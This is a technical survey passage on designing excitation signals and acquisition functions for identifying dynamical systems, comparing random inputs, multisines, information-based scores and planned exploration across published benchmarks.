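The experimenter can find a starting value for the hold time by applying a constant action and measuring the time constant, which is how long the state takes to cover 63 per cent of the distance to its final value. In the example it is about 9.5 steps, in the middle of the range of 5 to 15 that gave a reasonable compromise earlier. A machine with both fast and slow parts has several time constants, so no single hold time suits all of it, and random hold times, pink noise or a multisine would be better.

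*Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), a guide for practitioners, recommends that the sine waves in a multisine cover the frequency band of interest and be spaced closely enough that no sharp resonance falls between them. Closer spacing requires a longer period. The guide also recommends measuring about three periods, then repeating the experiment with new random phases if possible. In its example of two connected water tanks, the signal goes up to 0.0144 Hz, and each period has 1,024 samples, 4 seconds apart. A period therefore lasts about 68 minutes, and the signal can contain about 59 waves.

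For a linear system, increasing the input amplitude generally reduces the model's errors, but the actuator and safety limit how large the amplitude can be. For a nonlinear system, the amplitude also affects which states the data contain, so the signal should cover the range of amplitudes expected in use. Covering that range may still not be enough. The guide fitted a model of a Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, and tested it on two signals with almost the same maximum amplitude and power spectrum. One resembled the training signal. The other was a sweep that drove the oscillator through a much larger set of states, and the model's errors were much larger on the sweep.

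*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* compared swept sines and multisines with a policy trained to visit new cells of the state space. On a mass with a nonlinear spring and on a Van der Pol oscillator, the policy gave the best overall coverage under the same amplitude limit. The policy was trained on the exact equations of each system, which an experimenter would not have. But its signals excited resonances and varied in amplitude, two features an engineer can build into a preset signal by hand.

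### Random actions against random policies

*Random Actions vs Random Policies* (Hanna, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) compared two ways of collecting the first data for a dynamics model. The first method divided each episode into equal stretches and held a new uniformly drawn action through each stretch. The second used a new random neural network, with two hidden layers of 10 units, to generate the actions in each episode. A hybrid used each method for half of the episodes. The dynamics models were ensembles of neural networks.

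The experiments used two simulated systems. In Ball In Cup, a ball hung on a string below a cup, and the learner controlled the cup's position. The ball moved upwards only if the cup swung it. The other system was a torque-driven arm with 20 joints, with or without walls around it. An episode ended as soon as the arm hit a wall or itself. The table gives the mean forecast errors over a full episode, which was 300 steps for the ball and 250 for the arm.

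| System | Episodes of data | Random actions | Random policies | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball In Cup | 5 | 26.6 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Ball In Cup | 10 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Ball In Cup | 20 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Arm with walls | 5 | 1.08 | 16.3 | 1.07 |
| Arm with walls | 10 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Arm with walls | 20 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| Arm without walls | 5 | 2.6 | 20.4 | 2.4 |
| Arm without walls | 10 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
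| Arm without walls | 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On Ball In Cup, random policies swung the ball through a wider range of positions than random actions did. With 5 episodes, the one-step error was 0.022 for random policies and 0.054 for random actions. But the average of 26.6 in the table has a standard deviation of 57.9, so a few very bad forecasts probably account for much of it.

On the arm, the random policies did badly at first because they often pushed the torques to their limits, so the arm soon hit something and the episode ended. Hanna and colleagues counted the budget in episodes, so shorter episodes also meant fewer data points to learn from. Removing the walls did not solve the problem at 5 episodes, probably because the arm could still hit itself. By 10 episodes, the random policies had caught up on the walled arm.

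The hybrid was never the worst choice by a wide margin, so it is a sensible default for an unfamiliar machine. The sizes of the errors may be different for GPs, because a GP's predictions return to its prior mean away from the data and a neural network's need not. The differences in where the data fall would be the same with a GP, because they depend only on the policies and the machine.

### How much a designed input can gain on a linear system

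If the system is linear, there is a way to calculate how much any designed signal could improve on white noise. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues do this for their learner with a finite list of candidate systems. The learner can reject a wrong candidate only if its predictions differ from the true system's. In units of the noise variance, the expected sum of squared differences over the experiment is

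UᵀWU + a term due to the noise

U is the list of all the inputs, and W is a matrix that depends on the true system and the wrong candidate. To identify the true system with an error probability of at most δ, this sum must be at least 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) for every wrong candidate. For δ = 0.05, this minimum is 4.2.

If the average power of the input is limited and there is one wrong candidate, the best signal puts all its power along the eigenvector of W with the largest eigenvalue. White noise spreads its power evenly over all directions, so it achieves only the mean eigenvalue. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the mean shows how much a designed input could gain, apart from the contribution of the noise.

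Chatzikiriakos and colleagues give an example in which the gain is zero. The input sets one entry of the state, and one step later a tenth of that entry appears in another entry. In the wrong candidate, the fraction is a fifth. An input u therefore makes the two predictions differ by 0.1u, whenever it is applied. With a noise variance of 1, every eigenvalue of W is 0.01, so all signals of the same power are equally good.

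If we add d more state entries, each with its own input, that behave identically in both candidates, white noise divides its power among d + 1 inputs, only one of which helps tell the candidates apart. The best signal puts all its power into that input. The largest eigenvalue is still 0.01 but the mean is 0.01/(d + 1), so the designed input gains a factor of d + 1 over white noise.

Noise can reduce this gain considerably, because disturbances also move the state and help tell the candidates apart. For example, with d = 4, an average input power of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the noise contributes 0.01 per step to this separation, whatever the input. The designed signal adds another 0.01 and white noise input adds 0.002, so the designed signal is better by a factor of only 1.7. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the factor is 4.8. In a simulation of this second case, designed inputs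 identified the system much faster.

A gain is also possible with a single input if the system has memory. Suppose that in x′ = 0.9x + u only the coefficient 0.9 is in doubt. A constant input of 1 holds the state near 10, so the squared state is about 100. White noise of the same power gives an average squared state of 5.3, about 19 times less. But if the input coefficient is also in doubt, the constant input fails, because a state held at 10 fits a state coefficient of 1 and an input coefficient of 0 just as well as the true values. Large gains therefore depend on knowing which part of the system is uncertain.

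The best signal also depends on the true system, which the learner does not know. The algorithm that Chatzikiriakos and colleagues propose draws a candidate at random, favouring those that fit the data so far, and applies the input that would be best if that candidate were true. It then updates the odds and repeats. They ran two simulations on a system with three state entries and two inputs, with 100 runs of each:

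- In the first, the list had four candidates, which differed only in a few specific entries. The designed inputs raised the probability of the true system much faster than white noise did.
- In the second, the list had 20 further candidates, drawn at random around the true system. The designed inputs still did better, but by much less. An earlier design criterion that ignores the list did about as well as white noise, even though it had access to the true system.

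Designing the input signal may help a lot when an engineer knows most of the physics, a situation like the first simulation. It helps less when the engineer knows nothing about a roughly linear machine, which is closer to the second.

### When random inputs suffice on a nonlinear system

In a nonlinear system, some of the unknown behaviour may only appear in states that random inputs almost never reach. Mania, Jordan and Recht (2020), in *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees*, construct such a case. The state x is a vector with d entries, and the input is a vector of length at most 1. As long as the length of x is at most 1.5, the system follows

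x′ = 0.5x + u

When the state's length exceeds 1.5, an unknown matrix replaces the factor 0.5 that multiplies the state. Starting from zero, repeating the same input of length 1 gives states of length 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the third step crosses the threshold. In high dimensions, random inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the state's length stays around 1.15. To get past 1.5, successive inputs have to point in nearly the same direction, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the dimension d.

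Contact with an object has a similar effect on real machines. In simulations of a soft robot arm, *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* found that a model trained without an obstacle predicted that the arm would pass through one. In the paper's main comparison, random exploration led to about 4.6 times the prediction error of exploration aimed at uncertain states, measured on 17,451 held-out transitions.

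The system of Mania and colleagues changes abruptly at the threshold, but random inputs can also fail when the system is smooth, as the earlier example showed. Musavi and colleagues proved that random inputs suffice when the features are real-analytic. Suppose some weighted sum of the features were zero at every visited state-action pair. The data would then contain no information about that sum. But a real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set with no volume, such as a curve in a plane. If the noise and the random input together spread the next state-action pair over a region with volume, some of the data must fall outside that set, so every weighted sum of the features gets some excitation.

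It follows that the error of a least-squares fit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so four times as much data halves it. This is the same rate as for a linear system. The proof has several conditions:

- The noise and the random inputs are bounded, with a mean of zero and independent draws at each step.
- Neither of them takes only a discrete set of values. A binary sequence violates this, which is why the levels −π and π could hide a parameter.
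- The system is locally stable, meaning that bounded inputs and noise keep the state bounded. If it is not stable by itself, a known stabilising controller with random noise added to its actions will do, provided the control rule is also real-analytic.

The theorem gives a rate but no usable estimate of how long the experiment will take. Suppose the model of a pendulum includes both a spring force proportional to the angle and a gravity force proportional to its sine. For small angles, the two are almost identical, and their difference grows with the cube of the swing. Widening the swing from about 0.1 radians to 1 radian makes the difference roughly a thousand times larger, which reduces the data needed to separate the two forces about a millionfold. Random torques that barely move the pendulum would satisfy the theorem's conditions but require too much data to be useful in practice.

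Musavi and colleagues also compared random inputs with the active method of Mania and colleagues, which plans a route towards poorly explored combinations of features. The learner had to estimate the two unknown parameters of a simulated pendulum to a relative precision of 0.0001. The table gives averages over five runs, and its third column converts the steps into time on a real pendulum, at the simulation's 0.01 seconds per step.

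| Inputs and estimation method | Steps needed | Time on a real pendulum | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, least squares | 160,000 | 27 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Active, least squares | 41,000 | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Random, set membership | 3,500 | 35 seconds | 187 seconds |

Active exploration needed about a quarter of the steps, but changing the estimation method saved far more. Set membership discards every parameter value that could explain the data only with disturbances larger than a known limit. It works well only if that limit is correct and the disturbances sometimes come close to it. The comparison is also inexact, because the stopping rule for set membership used the width of the remaining set instead of the actual error. Still, it suggests checking for unused knowledge about the disturbances before working on better inputs.

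All these results assume known features, and Musavi and colleagues leave models without them, such as GPs, to future work. Functions drawn from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel are real-analytic, but with noisy data a GP still needs measurements near every place where it has to be accurate, so random inputs are enough only if they reach all of those places.

### When to start with random inputs, and when to stop

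Random inputs are the natural choice for the first round, when there is no data to plan from. Even the active method of Mania and colleagues requires an initial dataset that excites every feature to some extent. A reasonable first round holds each action for about one time constant and uses many amplitudes. It can also include some random policies if the machine can run them safely.

After each round, several checks can show whether the same kind of input is still worth using:

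- *Newly visited cells.* The space-filling policy described above received a reward for each cell it visited for the first time, and the same count works as a gauge for any signal. If the latest run added almost no cells and much of the region of interest is still empty, more of the same will not fill it.
- *The weakest direction.* For a model with known features, the experimenter can add up φφᵀ over all the data, where φ is the column of feature values at each step. The error bound of Mania and colleagues shrinks at the usual rate only if the smallest eigenvalue of this sum grows in proportion to the number of steps. If it stays flat, its eigenvector shows which combination of features the inputs are failing to excite.
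- *The GP's variance over the region of interest.* If another run hardly lowers it, the new data are probably repeating the old. The comparison should use the same hyperparameters before and after the run, since refitting them also changes the variance.
- *Errors on a different signal.* *Nonlinear System Identification* recommends testing on every kind of input that the model will meet in use. A model that predicts well on fresh random inputs but badly on a slow sweep lacks data from the states that the sweep reaches.

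When the error curve flattens, the need for different inputs depends on the size of the remaining errors. If they have fallen to the noise level throughout the region of interest, there is little left to learn. Otherwise, the easiest remedy is to change the signal, with a longer hold time, a different amplitude or a constant push in one direction. Planned exploration becomes worth the extra effort when these changes still leave part of the region unvisited.

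## Scoring a candidate measurement by how much it would teach the model

An acquisition function uses the current model to score each candidate state-action pair, so the experimenter can compare measurements before making them. Some common scores look different but always rank single measurements in the same order, while others lead to quite different data.

### Variance, entropy and information gain

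The simplest score is the posterior variance v(z). The differential entropy of a Gaussian quantity measures how spread out it is, and depends only on its variance:

H = ½ log(2πe v)

Alpcan (2011), in *Dual Control with Active Learning using Gaussian Process Regression*, an early use of entropy to choose measurements for GP dynamics, warns against equating entropy with information. Information is the drop in entropy that a measurement brings. Before a measurement at z, the reading has variance v(z) + σ². If the experimenter already knew f(z), only the noise variance σ² would remain. The difference between the two entropies is the information gain:

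½ log(1 + v(z)/σ²)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The table uses the earlier example, with a length scale of 1, a signal variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and one measurement at 0.

| Place of the second measurement | Variance | Entropy of f | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 again | 0.01 | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| One length scale away | 0.64 | 1.19 | 2.08 |
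| Far away | 1 | 1.42 | 2.31 |

All three columns rise together, so the three scores lead to the same next point. The logarithm only compresses the differences. One length scale away, the variance is at 64 per cent of its maximum and the information gain is at 90 per cent of its maximum.

Variance and information gain can rank candidates differently when the noise varies from place to place. A candidate with variance 0.5 and noise variance 0.5 yields 0.35 nats, whereas one with variance 0.1 and noise variance 0.01 yields 1.20. The rankings can also differ when the model has several outputs. Suppose the variances of a pendulum's angle and velocity are 1 and 0.01 at one candidate, and 0.4 and 0.4 at another, with noise variance 0.01 on each output. The first candidate has the larger total variance, 1.01 against 0.80, but the second has the larger total information gain, 3.71 nats against 2.65.

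The difference is largest when the experimenter scores several measurements together. Their joint information gain is

½ log det(I + K/σ²)

where K now holds the current covariances between the candidates. With no data, two distant measurements offer 4.62 nats, and two measurements a tenth of a length scale apart offer only 2.85. Adding up the initial variances gives 2 in both cases, so it counts much of the same information twice.

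### Information about parameters

For a model that is a weighted sum of known features, f(z) = wᵀφ(z), classical experiment design scores a measurement by how much it narrows down the weights w. The most common criterion, D-optimality, maximises the determinant of

M = Ω₀⁻¹ + Σ φ(zᵢ)φ(zᵢ)ᵀ/σ²

where Ω₀ is the prior covariance of the weights and the sum runs over all measurements. A larger determinant means a smaller confidence ellipsoid for the weights. One more measurement at z multiplies the determinant by 1 + v(z)/σ², where v(z) = φ(z)ᵀM⁻¹φ(z) is the model's variance at z. D-optimality therefore ranks single measurements exactly as the variance does.

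For a linear model, this score rightly favors sending the system to extreme states. One reading at 10 determines the slope of a line through the origin as well as 100 readings at 1. With richer features, however, some weights may hardly affect predictions in the region of interest. Arbelaiz and colleagues point out that learning more about the weights then need not improve those predictions.

A GP has hyperparameters in place of weights, and these too can be the target. Nguyen and Nghiem (2026), in *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design in Machine Learning-Based Building Energy System Identification*, test a score that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix

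Fᵢⱼ = ½ tr(C⁻¹ (∂C/∂θᵢ) C⁻¹ (∂C/∂θⱼ))

Here C = K + σ²I covers the data so far plus the candidate, the θs are the logarithms of the hyperparameters, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This score ranks candidates differently from the variance. Suppose only the length scale is uncertain in the one-measurement example. A second measurement four length scales away has nearly the highest possible variance, but it gives almost no information about the length scale, because the two measurements are almost uncorrelated for any length scale near 1. The Fisher information about the length scale peaks when the two measurements are about half a length scale apart.

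### Counting the effect on a whole region

The scores that depend on v(z) alone ignore what a measurement at z does elsewhere. After a measurement at z, the variance at another point z′ falls to

v(z′) − c(z′, z)² / (v(z) + σ²)

where c(z′, z) is the current covariance between f(z′) and f(z). Adding up the reduction over the region of interest R gives the averaged-variance score:

∫ c(z′, z)² dz′ / (v(z) + σ²), with z′ running over R

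Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024), in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, note that several fields reinvented this score under different names, including integrated mean squared prediction error and "active learning Cohn". The closest criterion in classical design is V-optimality, which minimises the variance of the predictions at a finite list of points.

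If the region is the interval from −2 to 2, with the same kernel and no data, every point has variance 1 and so gets the same variance score. But a measurement at the centre removes 44 per cent of the total variance over the interval, while one at the edge removes 22 per cent, because half of its effect falls outside. After a first measurement at the centre, the variance is highest at the two edges. A second measurement at an edge removes 34 per cent of the remaining total, whereas one at about 1.3 from the centre removes 45 per cent.

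A point at the edge of the region has data on one side only, so its variance tends to stay high, and a rule that selects for high variance keeps choosing boundary points. Reichel and Hirche also call this suboptimal. A measurement at the edge removes less variance across the region than one in the centre, and the difference grows with the number of inputs. If the pendulum's region of interest is four length scales wide in each of its three inputs, a first measurement in a corner removes only about an eighth as much variance as one in the centre.

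Information can be targeted at a region too, in two ways that behave differently. Arbelaiz and colleagues compute the information that a measurement gives about f at each point of the region separately, and average the results:

average over z′ in R of ½ log(v(z′) / v(z′ after measuring at z))

On the empty interval this gives 0.50 nats for the centre and 0.25 for the edge, the same two-to-one ratio as the averaged variance.

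The alternative is to treat the region as a single unknown. Region-targeted scoring of this kind for GP dynamics goes back to Capone, Noske and colleagues (2020), in *Localized active learning of Gaussian process state space models*. Alpcan had already proposed summing information over a whole domain, with the maximum variance as a cheap approximation. Capone and colleagues instead choose a bounded part of the state-action space, represent it by a grid of reference points, and compute the mutual information between the candidate reading and readings at all those points:

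½ log((v(z) + σ²) / (v(z | R) + σ²))

Here v(z | R) is the variance that would remain at z if the experimenter also had a noisy reading at every reference point. With reference points at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the score is 1.97 nats at both the centre and the edge of the region, and it drops to 0.32 at 3, one length scale outside. This score therefore keeps the system inside the region but does not steer it away from the edges, whereas the averaged scores do both.

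### Disagreement and distance

An ordinary neural network outputs a prediction with no variance. The usual substitute is to train N networks and measure how much they disagree:

(1/N) Σ ‖fᵢ(z) − f̄(z)‖²

where f̄ is their average prediction. Machine learning researchers call this query by committee. Typically each network trains on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement. The networks then agree where data are dense and may differ elsewhere, so the disagreement plays the role of v(z). It works only if the networks really are different, since networks that all extrapolate in the same wrong way produce no disagreement.

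Other scores need no uncertainty estimate at all. The simplest is the distance from z to the nearest existing measurement. Xie and Bemporad (2025), in *Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification*, combine distance with the model's actual errors:

Σ wᵢ(z) rᵢ² + δ (2/π) arctan(1 / Σ ‖z − zᵢ‖⁻²)

Each rᵢ is the model's error at the measured point zᵢ, and the weights wᵢ(z) are proportional to 1/‖z − zᵢ‖² and add up to 1. The first term is therefore large near points where the model fits badly. The arctangent term is zero at measured points and approaches 1 far from all of them, and the constant δ sets its importance.

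Noise also causes errors, so the first term can lead the system to places that are merely noisy. Eren and Oztop (2024), in *Sample Efficient Robot Learning in Supervised Effect Prediction Tasks*, try to correct for this by favouring places where errors have recently been falling. In their task, the robot can set the starting position freely.

### Why picking the best point each time works for static maps

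The obvious way to use any score is to take the highest-scoring measurement, update the model, and repeat. This greedy method has a performance guarantee when the score is information gain and the experimenter can measure anywhere. The guarantee relies on submodularity, which means that having more data beforehand never makes a measurement more informative. In the example, a measurement at 1 gives 2.31 nats with no earlier data and 2.08 nats after a measurement at 0.

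Suppose the best possible set of n measurements is worth B nats, and the greedy rule has collected G so far. Adding the whole best set to the existing data would bring the total to at least B. By submodularity, the gains of its n members, each taken alone, must add up to at least B − G, so at least one of them is worth (B − G)/n. The greedy choice is at least as good, so every step closes at least 1/n of the gap. After n steps, the gap is at most

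(1 − 1/n)ⁿ B ≤ B/e

and the greedy rule has at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible information, or 63 per cent. This is a worst case.

Capone and colleagues cite the 63 per cent guarantee for their regional score from earlier work on sensor placement, but it does not hold for every target. Suppose we want to learn only the slope of a line whose height and slope are both unknown, each with prior variance 1. With the same noise as before, a reading at 0 alone gives no information about the slope. After a reading at 1, the reading at 0 gives 1.6 nats, because the two together show how much the line rises. Earlier data makes the measurement more valuable here, and a greedy rule can miss that gain.

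A dynamical system violates the more basic assumption that every candidate is available at every step. The learner can freely choose only the current input, and each choice changes which state-action pairs are available next.

Suppose the learner has already tried many inputs near x = 0 in the system x′ = 0.9x + u, so every input available there has a low score. Holding the input at 1 for 15 steps would take the state to 7.9, where a measurement is worth the full 2.31 nats, but the score of a single step does not include that later gain. Ignoring later gains is probably also why the one-step rule of Buisson-Fenet and colleagues covered so little of the pendulum's region of interest.

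The proof also assumes fixed hyperparameters. If the model refits them after each step, the value of the earlier measurements changes as well.

### Comparisons between scores

Capone and colleagues compared their regional score with a greedy entropy rule on four simulated systems, using 50 random starting points for each. The regional score gave the better model every time, as measured by RMSE at 500 random points in the region of interest. On a system resembling a vehicle crossing a bumpy surface, the entropy rule did not reduce this error in 400 steps, because the state space was unbounded and the system could keep reaching new states outside the region.

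However, the comparison does not separate the effect of the score from that of planning, because the regional method steered towards its target over a horizon of 10 steps while the entropy rule was greedy. The calculation on the interval suggests that much of the score's own benefit comes from keeping the system in the region. If so, an entropy rule confined to the same region might have gained part of that benefit.

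When a system changes over time, the best place to measure also depends on how long the result will stay useful. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer treat time as an additional input of the GP and average the remaining variance over a future period as well as over the region. A reading at the edge of the region is then an especially poor choice, because it does little to reduce the variance at the later times and places included in the average.

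They tested this time-aware score on two artificial systems, one with seasonal changes and one with steady drift, using 8 initial and 100 further measurements. Over 450 runs of the seasonal system, the time-aware score reached the same median error after 30 per cent of the experiment as the entropy score did after 50 per cent. On the drifting system, it beat the entropy score in every comparison. Its advantage over the ordinary averaged variance on the seasonal system was smaller and mostly early, and the ordinary version did better for much of the second half of the experiment.

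The third test was a model of the pressure in a fuel injection system, which depends on the current and previous three values of two inputs. With the time-aware score, the model reached in 250 steps the error that it reached in 1,000 with the entropy score. This task is easier than steering a state through unknown dynamics, because the learner could choose both current inputs freely and the rest of the model's input was the record of its earlier choices.

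When Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer removed the seasonal change, the entropy score performed best. They refitted the hyperparameters throughout their experiments, and they note that machine learning researchers, who also refit them, favour entropy, while statisticians, who tend to keep them fixed, usually favour the averaged variance. The averaged variance's advantage in the interval example depends on a correct length scale, so it may shrink or reverse while the model is still estimating the length scale.

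### Comparisons with random inputs

Xie and Bemporad compared choosing inputs by score with choosing them at random on three simulated benchmarks: two connected water tanks, a chemical reactor that oxidises ethylene, and an industrial robot arm. After 40 to 100 random samples, each method chose one input at a time from a fixed list. They used two types of neural network. The first predicted the next output from the last three inputs and outputs, and the second was a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state. The table gives the percentage of the variation in the test outputs that the final models failed to explain, averaged over 30 runs for the first type and 10 for the second.

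| System and network | Random | Distance | Distance in inputs and outputs | Errors plus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, last three values | 2.08 | 1.83 | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Tanks, recurrent | 3.33 | 3.36 | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Reactor, last three values | 7.43 | 7.12 | 7.13 | 7.04 |
| Reactor, recurrent | 7.78 | 7.21 | 7.19 | 7.22 |
| Robot arm, last three values | 1.84 | 1.45 | 5.26 | 1.38 |
| Robot arm, recurrent | 7.96 | 6.78 | 10.94 | 4.21 |

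The score that combines errors and distance beat random inputs in every row, but usually not by much. It nearly halved the unexplained variation only on the robot arm with a recurrent network. On the tanks, the test inputs were also random, which gives random training data an advantage.

The score that also rewards distance between outputs did much worse than random inputs on the robot arm. It drove the arm outside the output range of −0.4 to 0.4 by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.01 for random inputs. It probably used its measurements on behaviour that the test didn't cover, like the entropy rule on the unbounded surface.

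Choosing inputs by committee disagreement did worse than choosing them at random, and Xie and Bemporad left it out of their results. Their committee may have been too uniform, since it consisted of parallel copies of one model and all but one of them learned from each new sample.

Nguyen and Nghiem obtained better results with a committee of 10 networks, each trained on a separate resample of the data. They simulated the heating of a room, with the temperature and flow of the supplied air as inputs and a measurement every five minutes for a day. Starting from 10 data points, the average error over the first two hours was 42 per cent lower with inputs chosen by the committee than with random inputs. By the end of the day, random inputs gave a slightly lower error, 2.11°C against 2.15°C.

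They also tested eight scores with a GP. The table gives the RMSE in degrees Celsius after 12 hours for six of them. The limits are the largest changes allowed in air temperature and flow between steps.

| Score | 2 starting points, limits 0.8°C and 2% | 2 starting points, limits 2°C and 5% | 10 starting points, limits 8°C and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 5.47 | 4.56 | 2.30 |
| Distance | 6.86 | 6.65 | 2.44 |
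| Errors plus distance | 2.50 | 2.20 | 2.37 |
| Variance | 2.69 | 2.07 | 2.29 |
| Averaged variance | 2.80 | 2.41 | 2.73 |
| Fisher information | 2.74 | 2.17 | 2.43 |
| Hyperparameter uncertainty ratio | 5.03 | 4.90 | 4.65 |

The last score divides the variance that accounts for uncertain hyperparameters by the ordinary variance. Choosing inputs by this score was no better than choosing them at random in most comparisons, probably because the ratio can be large where both variances are small.

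The best score cut the error by 54 per cent with two starting points, but almost all of that advantage was gone with 10 starting points and loose limits. The third setting changed both the starting data and the limits, so it does not show which mattered. The limits probably played a part, since loosening only the limits, from the first setting to the second, lowered the error of random inputs after 24 hours from 3.53 to 2.52. Under tight limits, independent random inputs make small steps that largely cancel. A preset signal that keeps moving in one direction, which Nguyen and Nghiem did not test, might have closed some of the gap without any model.

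Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences among the better scores are too small to rank them. The averaged variance covered only the inputs available at the current room temperature, so the experiment did not test averaging over a whole region.

### Computing cost and choosing a score

The amount of computation depends on the number of data points n, the number of reference points m in the region, and, for parametric models, the number of features p.

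| Score | Computation per candidate grows with |
|---|---|
| Distance, or errors plus distance | n |
| Variance, entropy or information gain of a GP | n² |
| Averaged variance of a GP, by formula | n² |
| Variance or information averaged over reference points | n² + nm |
| Joint information with the reference points | (n + m)² |
| D-optimality with known features | p² |
| Fisher information about GP hyperparameters | n³ |
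| Disagreement of N networks | N predictions |

The GP scores also require factorising the kernel matrix after each refit, which takes computation that grows as n³, or (n + m)³ for the joint information. A committee needs N rounds of training instead. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer show that the integral in the averaged variance has an exact formula for the squared-exponential kernel if the region is a box or has Gaussian weights. With this formula, the computation for the averaged variance grows no faster than for the variance alone.

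Even scores that take little computation can be too slow for a fast machine. On the tanks, which were sampled every 500 milliseconds, Xie and Bemporad's preferred score took 91 milliseconds on average, and 636 at worst, to choose from a list of 1,001 inputs. The robot arm is sampled every half millisecond. For such systems, they suggest running the algorithm on a simulation and replaying the saved inputs on the machine.

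The averaged variance is a good default for a GP with a bounded region of interest and a fairly well-known length scale. If the region is many length scales wide and has only one or two inputs, few measurements fall at the edges, and the plain variance restricted to the region works nearly as well. Information gain is a better choice when there are several outputs or the noise is uneven. For a drifting system, the average should also cover the period in which the model will be used. D-optimality suits a model with known features when all its weights matter.

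When the dataset is small and the hyperparameters are still uncertain, the Fisher information is worth computing. In the building simulation with two starting points and the looser limits, it gave the lowest average error over the day. Committees of neural networks have had mixed results, so with these models it is sensible to compare the score with random inputs in simulation before using it on the machine.

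## Planning a route to informative states through a system not yet known

A score rates a single measurement, but the system must first reach the state where it is taken. In the earlier example, x′ = 0.9x + u with u between −1 and 1. Suppose the model is accurate for states up to 4 and uncertain beyond. If the state starts at zero and the input stays at 1, the state is 3.4 after four steps and 4.1 after five. A plan that covers five state-action pairs, starting with the current one, therefore scores almost nothing whatever its inputs are. With six pairs, the best plan just reaches the uncertain region, and with 15 it ends near 7.7. The number of state-action pairs in a plan is the planning horizon, M.

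### Four procedures

One-step greedy exploration is the simplest procedure:

1. At the current state x, find the action u with the highest variance v(x, u).
2. Apply it and record the next state.
3. Refit the model and repeat.

The search covers only the entries of the action, so it takes little computation, but the rule doesn't account for the state an action leads to. In the example, suppose the rule starts with no data and first applies an input of 1. The state moves to 1. There, the model's prediction is most uncertain for an input of −1, so the rule chooses that input and the state moves back to −0.1.

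Target-then-steer exploration chooses a distant state first and works out the route afterwards:

1. Search the whole region of interest for the state-action pair (x*, u*) with the highest variance, as if the experimenter could measure anywhere.
2. Using the model's mean prediction, compute M actions that should bring the state to x*.
3. Run those actions, then apply u*.
4. Refit the model to everything recorded on the way, and repeat.

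The steering step minimises the squared distance to x* plus a penalty on large actions, which is much easier than maximising variance along a route. Capone and colleagues also separate the choice of informative points from the steering, and can solve the two optimisation problems in parallel. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues point out that the 63 per cent guarantee for greedy selection applies here only if the targets come from a finite list, the search always finds the best target, and the system reaches it. These conditions do not hold in practice.

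The other two procedures optimise the whole sequence of actions together. They look for the u₀, …, u_M₋₁ that maximise

H(x̂₀, u₀) + H(x̂₁, u₁) + … + H(x̂_M₋₁, u_M₋₁)

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, x̂₀ is the current state, and each later x̂ is the model's mean prediction from the pair before it. With replanning, the experimenter

1. finds the best M actions,
2. applies only the first,
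3. refits the model and plans again from the new state.

With plan-then-run, the experimenter

1. finds the best M actions,
2. applies all of them,
3. refits the model to the M new data points and plans again.

For an experiment of 300 steps with a horizon of 15, replanning solves 300 optimisation problems and refits the model 300 times, while plan-then-run does each 20 times. Replanning took so much computation that Buisson-Fenet and colleagues ran only 10 trials of it, against 100 of every other method. They also warn that replanning can become short-sighted. If many plans have nearly the same score, the best one may change at every step, so the system starts in one direction and then turns back.

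Adding up scores along a route counts some information more than once. In the example, an input of 1 holds the state at 10. If that pair is new to the model, the information gains for ten steps there add up to 23.1 nats, but ten repeated measurements together give only 3.5 nats. Replanning reduces the effect of this overcounting because the variance drops after the first measurement and the next plan goes elsewhere, whereas plan-then-run carries out all ten steps. *Multi-Step Gaussian Process Propagation for Adaptive Path Planning* (2026) reports that earlier path planners also ignored the effect of samples within the horizon on the GP.

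### A benchmark on five simulated systems

Buisson-Fenet and colleagues compared the four procedures with two preset signals in simulations from 2019. The systems, with their number of state entries in brackets, were a pendulum (2), a two-link robot arm (4), a double pendulum on a cart (8), a unicycle (6) and a running robot (18). The horizon was 10 steps for the running robot and 15 for the others. On each system, every method started from the same resting state and collected the same number of data points. The table gives the final RMSE at random state-action pairs, with the coverage of the region of interest in brackets.

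| Method | Pendulum | Two-link arm | Double pendulum on cart | Unicycle | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary sequence | 5.7 (22%) | 5.2 (53%) | 2.00 (67%) | 3.3 (66%) | 5.1 (51%) |
| Chirp | 9.0 (14%) | 11.1 (20%) | 1.89 (72%) | 4.2 (42%) | 5.6 (54%) |
| One-step greedy | 9.9 (11%) | 11.3 (16%) | 1.92 (68%) | 4.2 (52%) | 5.4 (67%) |
| Target-then-steer | 5.8 (22%) | 6.9 (40%) | 2.03 (64%) | 3.1 (66%) | 5.1 (57%) |
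| Replanning | 1.4 (46%) | 5.2 (53%) | 1.79 (75%) | 2.9 (66%) | 4.2 (69%) |
| Plan-then-run | 2.5 (37%) | 5.0 (52%) | 1.79 (76%) | 3.0 (66%) | 4.8 (65%) |

Greedy exploration did worse than the binary sequence on four of the five systems, and it was the worst method on the pendulum and the arm. Seeking uncertainty without looking ahead can therefore be worse than ignoring the model. The greedy rule probably kept reversing the torque, as in the small example, whereas a binary sequence sometimes pushes in one direction for several steps by chance.

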